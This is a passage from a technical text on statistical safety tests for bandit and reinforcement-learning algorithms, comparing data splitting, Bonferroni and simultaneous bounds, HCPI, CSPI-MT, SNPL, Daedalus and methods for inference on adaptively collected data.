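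Choosing by reward alone can also inflate the error rate. If the noise in the rewards is independent of the noise in the safety outcomes, the choice has no effect on the safety test. But both measurements usually come from the same patient, and a patient who recovers well may also tolerate the drug well. If the two kinds of noise have a correlation of 0.5 and the ten actions have equal mean rewards, picking the action with the highest average reward raises the error rate of a 5% test to about 17%.

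### Why a separate test sample restores the level

The learner can avoid this bias by splitting its observations into independent training and test samples. It picks a candidate action â using only the training sample, then tests â using only the test sample.

To see why this works, take any unsafe action a. By the definition of the level, a passes on the test sample with probability at most α. The test sample is independent of the training sample, so this remains true whatever the training data turn out to be:

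P(a passes | training sample) ≤ α.

The training sample determines â. Whenever it leads the learner to an unsafe candidate, that candidate therefore passes with probability at most α. Averaging over all possible training samples gives

P(â is unsafe and passes) ≤ α · P(â is unsafe) ≤ α.

The proof doesn't depend on how the learner chooses its candidate. The learner can search through a thousand actions or use a badly wrong model of the rewards, and at worst good candidates will pass less often. The guarantee depends on the test's actual error rate, so if the t-test's error rate is 8% for some skewed outcome, the bound is 8% too. The guarantee also covers only one candidate per test sample. If a candidate fails and the learner tests another action on the same sample, it is again testing several actions, and its error rate can rise well above α.

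### What the corrections cost

Other corrections let the learner use all its data for both choosing and testing. With the Bonferroni correction, the learner tests each of K actions at level α/K and can pick any action that passes. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, so it is at most α even if the errors are dependent.

Simultaneous bounds also cover all the candidates, but they account for correlations between the estimates. The usual method simulates the estimates' joint normal distribution and finds the smallest multiplier of the standard error for which the lower bounds all hold at once with probability 1 − α. This helps when candidates share data, as two policies do if they treat mostly the same people. For separate drugs tested on separate patients, the bounds are almost the same as Bonferroni's.

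The table shows the calculated power for an action with the same margin as C (0.2), when the learner has 155 observations of that action and knows the noise level.

| Method | Observations used in the test | Multiplier of the standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, fixed in advance | 155 | 1.64 | 80% |
| Split, one fifth for training | 124 | 1.64 | 72% |
| Split, half for training | 77.5 | 1.64 | 55% |
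| Bonferroni, 4 actions | 155 | 2.24 | 60% |
| Bonferroni, 20 actions | 155 | 2.81 | 38% |
| Simultaneous bounds, 20 candidates with correlations of 0.9 | 155 | 2.17 | 62% |

Splitting the data reduces power by the same amount for any number of actions, while Bonferroni reduces it more as the number grows. Holding out half the data gives more power than Bonferroni when there are six or more actions, and holding out a fifth gives more power even with two. A learner that holds out half its data needs 310 observations of C to get back to 80% power, and one that uses Bonferroni over four actions needs about 238.

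These figures make splitting look better than it is, because they are calculated for a learner that proposes C. With a small training sample, the learner often proposes another action. Suppose the learner in the running example has 40 observations of each action, makes a single decision and, for simplicity, knows the mean rewards. With splitting, it uses 8 observations per action to pick a candidate and 32 to test it. The candidate is the highest-earning action predicted to pass from the training data or, if there is none, the action with the best safety record. With the other two methods, the learner tests each of the four non-default actions on all 40 of its observations and picks the highest-earning one that passes.

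| Method | Picks C | Picks B | Keeps the default | Picks an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35% | 61% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Bonferroni | 16% | 69% | 15% | 0.02% |
| Split, 8 and 32 observations | 12% | 42% | 45% | 0.03% |

Splitting does worst here, mainly because eight observations give a standard error of 0.35, which is too large to tell B, C and D apart. The learner proposes C or D when B would have passed, and it can't test B afterwards. The uncorrected method looks harmless here only because no unsafe action is close to the threshold. Bonferroni is the better choice when there are only a few actions.

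### High-confidence policy improvement

Splitting data to keep a test valid dates back at least to a 1975 note by the statistician David Cox, which *CSPI-MT* cites. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues used data splitting in high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), their method for choosing policies in reinforcement learning. In that setting, a policy makes a sequence of decisions, and the data are recorded sequences, called trajectories.

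HCPI has to evaluate policies that nobody has run, so it reweights trajectories from the old policy, giving more weight to those that the new policy would be more likely to produce. A companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), showed how to compute a lower confidence bound on a policy's performance using data from other policies.

A fifth of the trajectories go into the training sample and the rest into the test sample. For each policy it considers, the algorithm uses the training sample to predict the lower bound that the larger test sample would give. Among the policies whose predicted bound reaches the required minimum, it proposes the one with the highest estimated performance. If no policy reaches the minimum, it proposes the one with the highest predicted bound. It then runs a single test on the test sample and returns either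 the proposed policy or "no solution found", in which case the old policy stays in use.

With few trajectories, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training sample and then fail the test. To limit this, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, and use cross-validation on the training sample to decide how far the mixture may move from the old policy. They tried this on Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. The restriction reduced the number of trajectories that the version with a finite-sample guarantee needed to improve on the initial policy from 900 to 400. With 50 trajectories and no restriction, that version didn't change the policy in any of 100 trials.

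They also ran versions with the t-test and the bias-corrected bootstrap. Both needed less data, and the bootstrap needed the least. Reweighted returns often have a long tail of high values, which makes the t-test too cautious. In a simulation with a similarly skewed distribution, the t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% from 20 observations on. This is reassuring for reweighted rewards, but not for safety outcomes with rare serious harms, which have a long tail of low values.

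Satija and colleagues contrast HCPI with methods that restrict the candidates more directly. One such method lets a new policy differ from the baseline only for situation-action pairs that appear in the data more than a set number of times. In a bandit problem, this would mean proposing only actions with a minimum number of observations. This reduces the role of luck in the proposal but doesn't remove it. In the calculation with ten actions just below the threshold, the 40% figure is the same for any number of observations per action.

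### CSPI-MT: testing several candidates

HCPI uses 20% of the data to choose a single candidate, then tests it once on the other 80%. *CSPI-MT* keeps this split but may test several candidates on the larger part, using simultaneous bounds. It deals with threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score, such as a predicted benefit, reaches a cutoff. The goal is to find a cutoff that does better than the current one.

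A simpler version, CSPI, tests only the cutoff with the highest product of estimated gain and estimated probability of passing. Using the running example's true values in place of estimates, with 32 test observations per action, B scores 0.18 and C scores 0.15, so the rule would choose B, which earns less but is easier to certify. With 155 observations per action, C scores 0.40 and B scores 0.20, so the additional data would shift the choice to the action that earns more.

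CSPI-MT starts its shortlist with the cutoff most likely to pass. It then adds cutoffs with higher estimated gains, as long as the predicted simultaneous bounds for the whole shortlist stay above zero. After testing the shortlist on the other 80% of the data, it uses all the data to pick the cutoff with the highest estimated gain among those that passed. Reusing the test data is safe because the simultaneous bounds already cover every cutoff on the shortlist.

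The experiments used simulated data and data on 33,797 unemployed people from a French trial of job-search counselling. At a nominal error rate of 5%, both versions accepted a new cutoff more than twice as often as HCPI with a t-test did in two simulations, and 50% more often on the French data. HCPI with Hoeffding's bound never accepted a new cutoff, although at least half of the candidate cutoffs were better than the baseline.

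Testing several candidates can't explain most of this improvement, since CSPI tests only one. Both CSPI and the version that tests several candidates use a regression on people's features to remove predictable variation from the outcomes, which the paper's version of HCPI doesn't do. In the simulations, the features account for over 90% of the variance in outcomes, and the regression model has the correct form. The gains were smaller on the French data, where the true form was unknown. For a bandit learner with informative context, adjusting for features may help more than a better correction for selection.

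Another simulation measured the error rate when no cutoff was better than the baseline. Adopting the cutoff with the highest estimated gain, without any test, was wrong over 80% of the time. All the testing methods kept their error rates below the nominal level, for levels from 1% to 20%. The sample size is 12,000 in the text but 2,000 in the figure's caption. Even 2,000 is far more data than a bandit learner has after a few dozen rounds, so the result doesn't show that the asymptotic guarantee is reliable that early.

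### SNPL: choosing and testing on the same data

*SNPL* avoids data splitting by making the choice of action less sensitive to the data. It uses algorithmic stability, a concept from privacy research. A randomised selection rule is ε-stable if changing one observation multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. The smaller ε is, the less the selection can depend on chance patterns in the data, and the less the test has to correct for them.

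The compensation consists of testing at a stricter level α′. With ε = γ/√n, the formula is

α′ = (α − δ) · exp(−γ²/2 − γ√(ln(2/δ)/2)),

where γ is a constant set by the designer and δ can be any number between 0 and α. For α = 0.10 and γ = 0.1, the best choice of δ gives α′ ≈ 0.081, a small loss. For γ = 0.5, α′ drops to about 0.035.

To make the selection stable, the algorithm adds random noise to each policy's lower bound and to the cutoff of zero. It checks the policies in turn and shortlists those whose noisy bound exceeds the noisy cutoff, until the shortlist is full. It then computes simultaneous bounds for the shortlisted policies on the entire dataset, without adding noise. Among the policies that meet every safety requirement, it returns the one with the highest estimated reward. If none does, it returns the baseline.

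The main experiment tested 2,949 candidate policies for deciding who gets a text message from a large technology company. The aim was to increase user retention without raising costs by more than 50%, at a nominal error rate of 10%. The experiment compared SNPL with a Bonferroni correction over all the policies and with data splits that used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data for learning. With 12,000 observations and finite-sample bounds, SNPL returned a new policy in 99% of runs, compared with at most 34% for the other methods. With 1,000 observations and asymptotic bounds, it did so about 50% more often than the best alternative.

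None of the new policies that SNPL or Bonferroni returned violated a requirement, but up to 44% of those that data splitting returned did when it used asymptotic bounds and at most 500 observations. Splitting may still have stayed within its 10% error rate, because that rate is a share of all runs, including those that return no new policy. If splitting returned a new policy in fewer than 23% of runs, it violated a requirement in fewer than 10% of all runs. Someone who has to use the returned policy may still care more about the 44%.

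By the published formulas and settings, with 1,000 observations and asymptotic bounds, SNPL adds noise with a scale of at least 200 to each lower bound, while the outcomes range from 0 to 1. Its shortlist of ten policies therefore barely depends on the data. SNPL's advantage probably came from testing only ten policies, on all the data, in a setting where many policies were acceptable, rather than from how it chose them. The candidates were already good because the company had used most of its 1.2 million observations to construct them. Picking ten of them at random might have worked about as well.

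A second experiment, using simulated data with clearer differences between policies, supports this reading. Its candidate policies were based on simple cutoffs. With 2,500 candidates and 1,000 observations, SNPL returned a new policy in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for Bonferroni and 51% for splitting with a quarter of the data used for learning. With 500 candidates, the rates were 19%, 63% and 47%. Bonferroni performed well even with thousands of candidates because its multiplier grows slowly, from 1.28 for a single comparison to 4.1 for 5,000 at α = 0.10.

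Stability helps little when a bandit learner has only a few separate actions. A Bonferroni correction over four actions reduces power only slightly, and with tens of observations the noise would hide all differences between the actions.

### When the learner keeps acting

HCPI, CSPI-MT and SNPL each make one decision from a fixed dataset. A bandit learner decides in every round, and its decisions determine what data it gets next.

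Thomas and colleagues also present Daedalus, an online algorithm similar to the procedure at the start of this section, except that it tests whole policies. It keeps a list of accepted policies, which initially contains only the default. In each iteration, it runs the accepted policy with the best estimated performance for a set number of trajectories. It adds a fifth of the new data to the training sample and the rest to the test sample, then proposes and tests a candidate as HCPI does. If the candidate passes and looks better than every accepted policy, Daedalus adds it to the list and empties the test sample.

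Daedalus's error guarantee applies to each iteration separately. For k iterations, the original paper bounded the probability of accepting at least one unsafe policy by 2δ, where δ is the nominal error rate of each test. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05 and 20 iterations, the original bound is 10%, but the corrected one is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Thomas notes that it's unknown whether the tighter bound 1 − (1 − δ)^k holds, since the tests share training data. Even the tighter bound would allow a 64% probability of accepting an unsafe policy within 20 iterations.

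Emptying the test sample discards useful data, so Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps them. The old test data then influence which policy the algorithm runs next, and therefore the new training data and later candidates. In their experiments, the variant also uses the test data directly to estimate how well policies perform. A later candidate may therefore be chosen partly on the basis of the same data used to test it, and the proof no longer applies once the policy has changed. Thomas and colleagues expect this bias to be small compared with the benefit of a growing test sample.

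In experiments on three problems with a nominal error rate of 5%, Daedalus2 accepted no unsafe policies in two problems and had an error rate below 0.6% in the third, Mountain Car. As in other experiments of this kind, the rates may be low partly because few candidates were unsafe. Acting while learning also improved performance. After 200 trajectories in Mountain Car, Daedalus2 with the t-test or bootstrap reached a normalised performance of 0.70 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single decision based on 200 trajectories from the initial policy. Its later trajectories came from better policies, and these trajectories gave tighter bounds for policies that were better still.

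Daedalus can learn about new policies while running old ones because its policies choose actions at random, so an old policy sometimes takes the actions a new one would favour. A bandit learner whose default is a single drug gets no data about other drugs from using the default, so it needs extra rounds to try actions that haven't passed the safety test.

Other online methods use parts of the same idea. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* trains a new policy on data from the current one and switches when the data give enough confidence that the new policy performs at least as well. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) tests individual actions online, but its algorithm plays each action until the test shows that the action is unsafe.

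*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) splits data online in a different problem, deciding which patients need a diagnostic test and which the learner can classify without one. Its algorithm estimates the weights of its prediction model using only even-numbered samples, so that its estimates don't depend on each other. To keep the rate of wrong classifications below α, it uses a stricter target in round t, α minus √(ln(2t²/δ′)/(2t)), or zero if that is negative. With α = δ′ = 0.05, the target stays at zero for roughly the first 4,000 patients.

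The proof for a single test still holds in a bandit problem if the learner uses data only from exploration rounds, in which it draws the action at random, and assigns each of these rounds to the training or test sample in advance. The two samples are then independent, whatever the learner does in other rounds. But this leaves little data. In the running example, if a fifth of the 200 rounds are exploratory, each of the five actions gets about eight observations, with about six in the test sample. B then passes the test 34% of the time and C 12%.

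A learner that also tests on data from its other rounds has more observations, but they are not an ordinary random sample. *Efficient Inference Without Trading-off Regret in Bandits* (Deliu, Williams and Villar, 2021) lists biased estimates, too many false positives and reduced power among the consequences. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020) analyses an ε-greedy learner that chooses between two actions in two batches. If the actions are equally good, the usual estimate of the difference between them does not approach a normal distribution as the batches grow.

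## Testing with data the learner collected itself

The tests so far assume that the number of observations of an action is unrelated to their values. A bandit learner breaks this assumption because it plays an action more often after good results. Each new observation still comes from the action's distribution, but the average of the observations can be biased upward or downward, and the t-statistic may not follow its usual distribution.

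### How adaptive sampling biases an average

Suppose an action's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner plays the action once, and again only if the first reward was 1. The safety outcome is one minus the reward, as it would be if stronger doses both worked better and did more harm.

| First reward | Second reward | Probability | Average reward | Average safety outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
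| 0 | (not played) | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 0 |

Both true means are 0.5, but the expected average reward is 0.375 and the expected average safety outcome is 0.625. If the safety threshold is 0.6, this action is unsafe, but its expected average safety outcome is above the threshold.

The bias arises because the learner plays the action again after a lucky first reward but stops after an unlucky one. The second result pulls a high average back towards 0.5, while a low average stays uncorrected. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, for any fixed action and number of rounds, the average reward is too low in expectation if a higher average makes the learner more likely to play the action, and if an action's results don't affect how the learner chooses among the others. Greedy, ε-greedy, Thompson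 sampling and a common version of UCB all meet these conditions. The bias is large when the action's chance of being played again depends heavily on its average so far. Nie and colleagues expect this when a competitor's average is a moderate distance away, because one bad result changes that chance less if the two averages are very close or very far apart.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the size of the bias. If N is the number of times the learner plays the action,

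bias = −Cov(average, N) / E[N].

In the example, the average reward and N have a covariance of 0.1875 and the expected N is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125. The proof assumes only that each new observation has the right mean given everything before it, so the formula also applies to the average safety outcome, whose covariance with N here is −0.1875.

For a learner that pursues reward, the direction of the safety bias depends on how reward and safety are correlated. If patients who benefit more also suffer more side effects, the learner drops an action after results that were poor on reward but good on safety, so the average safety outcome is too high and the test errs towards declaring the action safe. If patients who benefit more also tolerate the drug better, the average safety outcome is too low and the test is too cautious. If benefit and side effects are independent, adaptive sampling doesn't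 bias the average safety outcome.

Choosing a candidate by its reward creates a bias with the opposite sign. In the previous section, a positive correlation made the chosen action look too safe. Shin and colleagues show that when a learner both samples and chooses adaptively, the net bias can be positive or negative.

### Why the t-statistic loses its usual distribution

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, describe a mild case with two equally good actions. The learner splits the first half of its rounds evenly, then plays the action with the higher average in 90% of the remaining rounds. The action that is ahead at halfway gets 70% of all rounds, and the other gets 30%. An action's final average is therefore more precise after a lucky start than after an unlucky one. Dividing by the standard error corrects for the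 difference in precision, but precision still depends on early luck.

The effect on a safety test in this example is small. In a calculation with normal noise of known size, a nominal 5% test passes an action right at the threshold 5.6% of the time if safety outcomes move exactly opposite to rewards, and 4.4% of the time if they rise and fall together. Even if the first stage is very short and the losing action gets no further rounds, the rate only reaches 7.4%.

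A bandit learner adapts its choices many times. Hadad and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling with three actions and found that ordinary confidence intervals missed the true mean far too often when the actions were equally good or nearly so. *Inference for Batched Bandits* explains why near-ties are difficult. When one action is clearly better, the learner settles on it in every run, so how often it plays each action becomes predictable. When two are equally good, which one the learner favours may vary from run to run, however much data it collects. Exact ties are rare, but at every sample size the normal approximation is still poor for some small difference between the actions.

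These are ties in reward, because reward determines what the learner plays. In the running example, D and E differ by only 0.2 in mean reward, so a learner that ignores safety may favour either for a long time. This can distort the safety tests for both.

### Why splitting past rounds doesn't solve the problem

The previous section used a random split to separate choosing from testing, but splitting the data afterwards isn't enough when the learner collected it adaptively. In the 0/1 example, suppose the learner tosses a coin to assign each result to a training or test sample. When the test sample isn't empty, its expected average safety outcome is 0.55, which is closer to 0.5 than 0.625 is, but still too high.

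The two samples are also dependent. If the training sample contains a second result, the learner must have seen a reward of 1 on the first play. The training sample then reveals that the first safety outcome was 0, even if that outcome is in the test sample. A proof that relies on the two samples being independent therefore does not apply.

To keep the samples independent, the learner would have to assign rounds in advance and never let test results affect which actions it plays. But the safety test is meant to decide which actions to play. The learner can instead test only on rounds in which it drew the action at random, as described earlier, though this discards most of its data. Several other methods try to keep more of it.

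| Repair | Hypothesis it tests | Guarantee | Minimum sampling probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weighting | One action's mean equals a given value | Asymptotic | Needed, though it may shrink slowly |
| Batch-wise estimation | Two actions' means differ by a given amount | Asymptotic | Needed, though it may shrink slowly |
| Randomisation tests | Two actions have the same outcome distribution, up to a constant shift | Exact in finite samples | Not needed |
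| Allocation probability test | Two actions have the same mean reward | Exact in finite samples for a known outcome distribution | Any probability above zero |
| Ordinary t-test with a stable algorithm | One action's mean equals a given value | Asymptotic | Not needed, but the algorithm must keep playing every action |

### Weighting results by their probability

Let e be the probability, given the record so far, that the learner plays action a in the current round. In inverse-probability weighting, the round's score is Y/e if the learner plays a and observes the outcome Y, and zero otherwise. Whatever happened earlier, the expected score is e · s(a)/e = s(a), the mean outcome of a. The average score over all T rounds is therefore an unbiased estimate of s(a), since T doesn't depend on the results.

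This can't work in the 0/1 example, because the probability of a second play is zero after a reward of 0. Suppose the learner instead plays again with probability 0.9 after a reward of 1 and 0.1 after a reward of 0. The expected value of the ordinary average safety outcome is then 0.6, while that of the weighted average is exactly 0.5. But in 2.5% of runs, the learner plays a second time despite the 10% probability, and both safety outcomes are 1. The weighted average is then (1 + 1/0.1)/2 = 5.5, even though the safety outcome can't exceed 1.

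Hadad and colleagues tame these extreme values in two steps. The first is to start from a guess m, such as the action's average in earlier rounds, and weight only the deviation from it:

Γ = m + (Y − m)/e if the learner plays a, and Γ = m otherwise.

A bad guess makes the score noisier but doesn't bias it. The second step is to give each round a weight h and compute

Ŝ = Σ hΓ / Σ h, with estimated variance V̂ = Σ h²(Γ − Ŝ)² / (Σ h)².

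For a safety test, Y is the safety outcome, and the action passes at a nominal 5% level if (Ŝ − τ)/√V̂ ≥ 1.645. The simplest weight is h = √e. A score's variance is roughly proportional to 1/e, so this weight makes every round contribute about the same variance, even when the learner's probability of choosing the action changes. The total variance is then predictable, and the statistic approaches a normal distribution. The weighted average has a small bias that vanishes as data accumulate.

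The weights recover most of the power that plain inverse-probability scores lose. Suppose a learner decides in advance to play C with probability 0.5 for 100 rounds and 0.1 for the next 100, which gives 60 observations on average. If it knows the noise level and has a good guess m, C passes 46% of the time with an ordinary average, 31% with unweighted scores and 42% with weights of √e. Hadad and colleagues also propose weights for Thompson sampling that rely even more on rounds in which the action was likely, and these gave narrower intervals in their simulations.

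The method requires known sampling probabilities, which excludes UCB because UCB picks its action deterministically. It also assumes that outcome distributions don't change over time and that the designer fixes T in advance. The sampling probability can fall over time, but in round t it must stay above C/t^α, for some positive constant C and some α below 1.

In the simulations, each of the three actions had a minimum probability of t^(−0.7)/3 of being chosen in round t, and the 95% intervals had roughly the right coverage. The worst action sometimes had only about 50 observations after 100,000 rounds. Hadad and colleagues take this small count as a sign that the approximation doesn't need an impractical amount of data, but over 200 rounds the same minimum guarantees each action fewer than five plays on average.

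The evidence from short experiments is less favourable. In the simulations in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, adaptive weighting exceeded its nominal error rate until samples reached about 500 observations. A higher minimum probability for each action would help, but it also causes violations. With a minimum of 0.1, a learner in the running example would play D and E a combined total of at least 40 times, on average, in 200 rounds.

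### One statistic per batch

If a learner updates its sampling probabilities only between batches of rounds, the observations within a batch behave like an ordinary random sample, given the past. *Inference for Batched Bandits* therefore computes a separate statistic for each batch. Suppose a batch has n rounds, with N₁ plays of a new action and N₀ plays of the default. Let Δ̂ be the difference between their averages and σ̂ the noise estimated from this batch alone. The statistic is

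Z = √(N₀N₁/n) · (Δ̂ − c)/σ̂,

where c is the difference under the null hypothesis. The test adds up the Z values and divides by the square root of the number of batches. Each Z is approximately standard normal whatever happened in earlier batches, so the combined statistic is too, even when the learner's preferences never settle.

The proof applies when the number of batches is fixed and the batch size n grows. In every batch, each action must have at least a minimum probability of being chosen. This minimum can shrink as n grows, but more slowly than 1/n. For small samples, the cutoff comes from simulated t-distributions with n − 2 degrees of freedom.

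A one-sided version suits a safety threshold defined relative to the default, with c as the largest acceptable decrease. The natural way to adapt the test to a fixed threshold is to compute an ordinary t-statistic for the new action in each batch, convert each one to the normal value with the same tail probability, and add up the results. This version can be exact if the outcomes are normal and every batch is sure to contain at least two plays of the action. But it loses an advantage of the original, which remains valid when both actions' means drift together over time, as they may when participants gradually lose interest in a health app. The original tolerates this drift because it cancels in the difference between the two actions.

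The batch-wise test counts every batch equally, so it loses power when an action's plays are spread unevenly across batches. If C gets 155 observations in one block, a test with known noise passes it 80% of the time. If those observations are split over five batches as 75, 50, 20, 5 and 5, the batch-wise test passes it 71% of the time.

*Inference for Batched Bandits* compared the methods on two actions, with batches of 25 and action probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The batch-wise test controlled its error rate more reliably than adaptive weighting up to about 300 observations. From 500, both were reliable, and adaptive weighting had slightly more power. A finite-sample bound had very low power by comparison. The batch-wise test also has low power when batches are small, because it estimates the noise separately in each batch. Deliu and Williams found that with batches of three, its power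 was below 10% at every sample size they tried, up to 150 participants.

### Tests that rerun the learner

A randomisation test relies on knowing the learner's algorithm. Its null hypothesis is that two actions have the same outcome distribution, which would mean the learner's choices between them had no effect on the outcomes. The test holds the outcomes fixed, reruns the algorithm many times to generate other sequences of actions, and computes the difference between the actions' averages for each sequence. The p-value is the share of sequences, including the real one, with a difference at least as large as the real one's. If the null hypothesis is true, the real sequence is no more likely than the generated ones to have an unusually large difference, so the false-positive rate is valid at any sample size.

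This simple version has no power with a deterministic algorithm such as UCB, since a rerun on the same outcomes produces the same actions. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) solves this by generating sequences in other ways and weighting each by its probability under the algorithm. The tests remain exact, and in simulations they have power even with deterministic algorithms. Power is highest when the generated sequences are varied but have similar weights.

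These tests can't be used directly to test safety. The hypothesis that an action's mean is below τ doesn't imply that the outcomes would have been the same under other actions, so the test can't hold the outcomes fixed. Nair and Janson can, however, test whether two outcome distributions differ by a constant shift. If the threshold is relative to the default, a designer can subtract the largest acceptable change from the new action's outcomes and test whether the adjusted outcomes match the default's. The result is exact if the new action shifts everyone's distribution equally. A drug that severely harms a few patients and leaves most unaffected violates that assumption.

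Deliu, Williams and Villar use the learner's probabilities of choosing each action as evidence. Their allocation probability test compares a new action with a control under Thompson sampling by counting the updates after which the learner gives the new action a probability above one half. If the new action is better, this should happen after nearly every update. The designer computes, usually by simulation, the distribution of this count when the two actions are equally good, and rejects equality if the real count is high enough. The test is exact only if the designer simulates the right outcome distribution, including the noise level. It needs no minimum probability beyond the one Thompson sampling provides, so the learner can pursue reward without restriction.

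In one simulation, 51 participants arrived in batches of three, and the new action was better by about 0.16 standard deviations. The test could reject only if all 17 counted updates favoured the new action. Its actual error rate was 7.3%. Its power was 25%, compared with 14% for adaptive weighting and 6% for the batch-wise test. This comparison may favour the new test, because the figures for the other two are for a nominal error rate of 5%. Power is low for all three mainly because the difference between the actions is small. An ordinary one-sided 5% test on 51 evenly split participants would have a calculated power of about 14%.

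Deliu and Williams also used the test in an online experiment in which 150 people each rated one of two kinds of message about managing their mood. Thompson sampling showed the first kind to 137 people and the second to 13. An ordinary comparison would have had little power with only 13 ratings of the second kind, but every counted update had favoured the first, and the allocation probability test rejected the hypothesis that the two kinds were equal.

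This is unsuitable as a safety test, though, because a learner's strong preference for an action is evidence of high reward, not of safety. In the running example, the test would most strongly support E, the most harmful action.

### Algorithms with predictable sampling

A designer can also keep the ordinary t-test and choose a learner for which it remains valid. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) uses a condition for this, called stability, that Lai and Wei introduced in 1982. An algorithm is stable if the number of times it plays each action, divided by a fixed number n*, approaches 1 as the number of rounds T grows. Each action has its own n*, which may depend on T but not on the results, and must grow without limit as T grows. If the number of plays is nearly fixed, it can't depend much on the results, so the averages are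 asymptotically normal, as with ordinary data.

*Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (2024) proves that UCB is stable with a bonus of √(2 ln T / n) for an action with n plays. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and builds confidence intervals as if the learner hadn't adapted. UCB is stable because it keeps all the upper bounds roughly equal, which determines how often it plays each action. Ignoring noise, a reward-seeking UCB learner in the running example would play A, B, C, D and E about 6, 9, 17, 44 and 124 times in 200 rounds, committing 168 violations. With 17 observations, C would pass a safety test about 21% of the time.

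Stability is easily lost. The MOSS algorithm improves on UCB's worst-case regret by a factor of √(ln T), partly by shrinking the bonus of actions it has played often. With five actions and 200 rounds, an action's bonus is zero after 40 plays. Beyond that point the learner compares averages alone, and how it divides its plays between two equally good actions can depend on luck. Praharaj and Khamaru prove that MOSS and eight related algorithms are unstable, and their simulations show that the averages aren't normally distributed. It is an open question whether any algorithm can be stable and also have the best possible worst-case regret. *Allocation Stability and Wald Inference under Variance-Aware UCB* (2024) finds that stability can also fail when the bonus depends on each action's estimated variance. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) makes Thompson sampling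 stable by adding optimism.

These results concern learners that pursue reward without a safety test. Adding a test can destroy stability for actions right at the safety threshold, where the error rate matters most. Suppose such an action earns a high reward. In some runs it passes early by luck and the learner plays it often. In others it keeps failing and the learner gathers only exploratory data on it. The number of plays then depends on the safety outcomes and doesn't settle near any fixed value. A proof that the original algorithm is stable therefore doesn't carry over to the algorithm with a test added.

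When the bandit has contexts, the whole table of features among treated patients has to become predictable, not just the number of plays. *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (2025) states this condition for LinUCB, a version of UCB that uses linear regression, and says it is unclear whether normal approximations can work without it or a similar condition.

If the regression model is also wrong, adaptive sampling can change the quantity that the regression estimates. In the earlier example, a drug was unsafe only for elderly patients with kidney disease, and the model had no term for the combination. With unlimited data from a learner that treats everyone, the model predicts a margin of +0.14 for these patients. If the learner instead treats equal numbers of patients who are only elderly, only have kidney disease, have both traits, or have neither, the same model predicts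 −0.25. Two hospitals running the same algorithm could settle on different policies and reach opposite conclusions about whether the drug is safe for these patients.

*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in trials where an algorithm pools data from all participants. In one such trial, an app decides twice a day whether to send someone a message encouraging them to brush their teeth. The paper shows that common estimates of a treatment's effect can be positive in a fixed share of repeated trials and negative in another fixed share, however many participants there are. This can happen with ε-greedy and Thompson sampling when the outcome model is wrong or responses change over time. If the algorithm is replicable, meaning roughly that repeated trials lead it to the same policies, many standard estimates converge to a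 single value. That value can still be wrong for an individual patient. For example, two hospitals that both treated everyone would agree on +0.14 for the elderly patients with kidney disease, whose true margin is −0.5.

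## Repeating the test as data arrive

A bandit learner usually repeats its safety test in every round, since each round may add a result. The designer has to correct for this repetition to guarantee that the whole run contains no violation, because every extra test gives an unsafe action another chance to pass. A per-round guarantee needs no correction. If a 5% test is valid in round 60, an unsafe action passes it in that round with probability at most 5%, however many tests came before.

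A test built for a single round is enough for the per-round guarantee only under two conditions. First, the learner must test afresh in each round. If it treats a pass as permanent, an action is available in round 60 whenever it passed in any earlier round, so the errors of all those tests add to the error rate in round 60. Second, the earlier tests must not influence the data. In a bandit problem they do, because the learner plays an action more often once it has passed. A designer who wants only the per-round guarantee may therefore still need a method built for the whole run.

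### How errors build up

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) studied how likely a researcher is to get at least one significant result in the first 50 tests of binomial, normal or exponential data. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, presented figures of this kind to cancer researchers. These figures apply to two-sided tests that compare two equally good treatments at evenly spaced times. The last column shows 5% divided by the number of tests.

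| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive at 5% per test | Level per test that keeps the total at 5% | Simple division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% | 1% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 37% | not given | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 53% | not given | 0.005% |

One-sided tests behave similarly. Testing twice at a one-sided 5% level raises the calculated false positive rate to 8.0%. The rate grows more slowly than the number of tests because successive tests share most of their data. Dividing the allowed error rate by the number of tests ignores this overlap, so it is stricter than necessary. For ten two-sided tests, it requires a difference of 2.81 standard errors, although 2.56 is enough. With unlimited tests, the chance of a false positive reaches 100% at any fixed cutoff, so no fixed cutoff works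 for a run that never ends.

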